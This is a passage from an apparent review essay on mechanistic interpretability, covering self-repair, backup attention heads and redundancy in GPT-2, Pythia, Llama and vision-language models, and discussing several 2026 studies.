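In another experiment, the backup heads received the residual stream that the name movers read, and they began to copy names. Both groups can evidently respond to the same information. But the intervention is drastic, because it is equivalent to zeroing every attention head and MLP layer between that point in the stream and the backup heads. It removes the name movers' output along with everything else those components write, so it can't identify what normally keeps the backups inactive. It changes nothing for backup heads 9.0 and 9.7, which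 already read the same stream as the name movers in layer 9.

Rushing and Nanda don't expect the hypothesis to cover every head. They suggest that previous-token and induction heads seemed to show no self-repair because models need these basic operations on every prompt and have dedicated heads for them. They also suggest that the S-inhibition heads may be an exception because they are part of a circuit too complex to repeat easily at several depths.

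Even if those impressions are right, they apply only to takeover. The IOI circuit has four induction heads that detect the same repetition at the same time. Losing one could be harmless because the other three still work, without any later head changing what it does.

### What the weights show about backup heads

If many heads can do the same job, their weights should show it. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* tests this without running the model. The method combines the weights that determine what a head writes with the model's token embeddings to score how strongly the head would promote each token when attending to any given token. To test for name copying in GPT-2 models, the researchers check whether each name's highest score is for that same name. A head counts as a name copier if this is true for at least 15% of names.

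In GPT-2 small, this method identified 21 name-copying heads besides the three name movers, so 24 of the model's 144 heads can copy names by this criterion. The 21 include six of the eight documented backups. The paper describes one of the two that the method missed as a backup for the negative heads.

The 15 name copiers that nobody had listed as name movers or backups appear to be genuine. When the researchers made each of these heads attend only to a name, the heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.94 with the scores from their weights. Whether a head attends to the name varies. Head 8.11, for example, scores 0.88 from its weights, but it scored only 0.23 on prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by a name, and 0.92 on prompts that listed names and repeated each one.

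So the ability to copy a name is much more common than its use on any one kind of prompt. This favours the view that backups are ordinary name copiers that usually act on other kinds of prompt. But the ability alone doesn't make a head a backup. Head 8.11 comes before all the name movers, so removing them can't change its output.

A backup head must attend to the right position and write the right output, but this method uses the weights to test only what a head would write. The threshold is also low, and a head that copies only 15% of names may be little use as a replacement.

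The number of name copiers differs greatly between models. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 1,024 heads, but the method finds 27 name copiers in the Pythia model and only 3 in the Llama model, even though the Llama test used a more lenient rank cutoff for names. The Llama model may rely on more than those three heads. Another 67 had scores above zero, and ablating all 70 lowered its accuracy at repeating names from 100% to 13%, while ablating 70 random heads had no effect.

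A similar ablation in Llama-3.1-70B had a different result. Removing all 154 heads with any score for replacing a noun with a pronoun left accuracy on that task at 98%. Other parts of the model may be able to perform the task, or these heads may not have been performing it on those prompts. We can't tell from the weights which explanation is correct.

### Is self-repair a by-product?

Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally. Repair by normalisation, which happens whether or not it helps the model, made them more cautious. They suggest that many other cases could also be uninteresting consequences of pushing a model away from its normal activations.

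Self-repair may be an artefact, a reaction to abnormal activations that reveals little about normal operation, or it may be a side effect of mechanisms that are useful on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda raise both possibilities, and the evidence for them differs.

The artefact explanation works well for rescaling, and it could account for some of the scatter between tokens, including cases where repair exceeds the loss. It works less well for takeover. Abnormal activations could easily disrupt later heads, but there is no obvious reason why disrupted heads should write the correct name. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups already mattered more after only a quarter of the name movers' output was removed, a much smaller disturbance than a full ablation.

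Takeover and released suppression are both more plausibly side effects. Copy suppression is useful on ordinary text with nothing ablated, so training had no need to select for the repair it causes. The same argument applies to takeover under iterative inference. On this account, the network has more than one head able to do the job, even though training didn't produce them to compensate for damage. A side effect can therefore be evidence of redundancy, unlike an artefact.

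Rushing and Nanda stop short of calling all repair a by-product, since normalisation explains only part of it.

### A search that found almost no backups

The best evidence for takeover comes from a task about names in one small model. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backups on a very different task and found almost none. Their prompts come in pairs such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for an animate noun like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an inanimate one like "storm". Their metric was the average logit of several hundred animate nouns minus that of several hundred inanimate ones.

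In each of four models, they used gradients to rank the connections between components, then chose a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. To search for a backup, they removed this circuit's connections and repeated the whole search on the rest of the model. They also repeated it after removing only the 20 most important connections. In the table, a value of 1 would mean the new circuit recovers the full difference between the prompts.

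| Model | Best new circuit, original circuit removed | Best new circuit, top 20 connections removed | Whole model without the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The last column shows that corrupting just 20 connections destroyed at least 94% of the effect, although every later component was free to respond. Corrupting other sets of 20 highly ranked connections did far less damage, so the number of corrupted connections doesn't explain the result by itself. The result for GPT-2 small contrasts with the IOI task, where losing three name movers barely affects the same model's performance.

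The first column is weaker evidence. The original circuits contained about 1,300 to 17,000 connections, so removing a circuit could easily remove its backups as well.

Even the result for 20 connections may show only that the model has no way around an early bottleneck, rather than no redundancy at all. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer ranked among the most important, and Punzo and colleagues think this layer prepares information about the verb for later use. If every route to the answer depends on that information, corrupting it at the start will make the model fail whether or not later components have backups.

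The replacement values also matter because each corrupted connection carried its value from the opposite prompt, so later components received evidence that the bridge had been flooded. A backup that responds to missing information might not respond to false information. Under iterative inference, the false signal could make the task appear complete, and the backup would then stay inactive. An ablation that removed the information about the verb without reversing it would be a fairer test of whether a backup takes over.

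Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their search doesn't rule out every form of distributed redundancy. A backup might need many more connections, or appear only with different prompts or a different objective. But their results show that a model can depend heavily on a few connections for one task even if it tolerates losing important heads on another.

### When many small contributions look like redundancy

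The first of the four categories is easily confused with something else, as a study of models that take both images and text shows. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. They kept only the examples where a model correctly answered this from memory and could also correctly name the colour in the picture when asked. They then identified heads that supported the answer from memory and zeroed them at the prompt's last position.

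In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen-VL model, zeroing all 21 of these heads changed the answer from the remembered colour to the one in the picture on 68.4% of examples. For 85.5% of the changed answers, no single-head ablation was enough to cause the change. In the three-billion-parameter PaliGemma model, which had eight such heads, the same was true of only 35.3% of changed answers. Ablating one particular PaliGemma head changed the answer on 58.7% of examples, while ablating the most influential Qwen head did so on 9.4%.

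Lietzow and colleagues call this redundancy, but they describe partial contributions that are too small individually and are needed together. In a hypothetical model where "red" leads "blue" by 4.0 logits and 21 heads each contribute 0.5 to that lead, ablating any one head leaves a lead of 3.5 and the same answer, while ablating all 21 reverses the answer. The answer survives each single ablation even though no head duplicates or replaces another. They report that ablating individual heads reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7, which fits this reading.

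Some takeover could also be happening. Counting changed answers can't distinguish takeover from contributions that simply add up, but measuring the interaction between the heads in logits would help.

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the amount of redundancy depends on the architecture, but the two models they compare also differ in size, which may matter as much. The most influential head changed 41.1% of answers in the three-billion-parameter Qwen model and 9.4% in the larger one. In PaliGemma, it changed 58.7% at three billion parameters and 18.1% at ten billion. The larger model in both families depended less on its most influential head, which could make single ablations look more harmless in larger models even if nothing in them acts as a backup.
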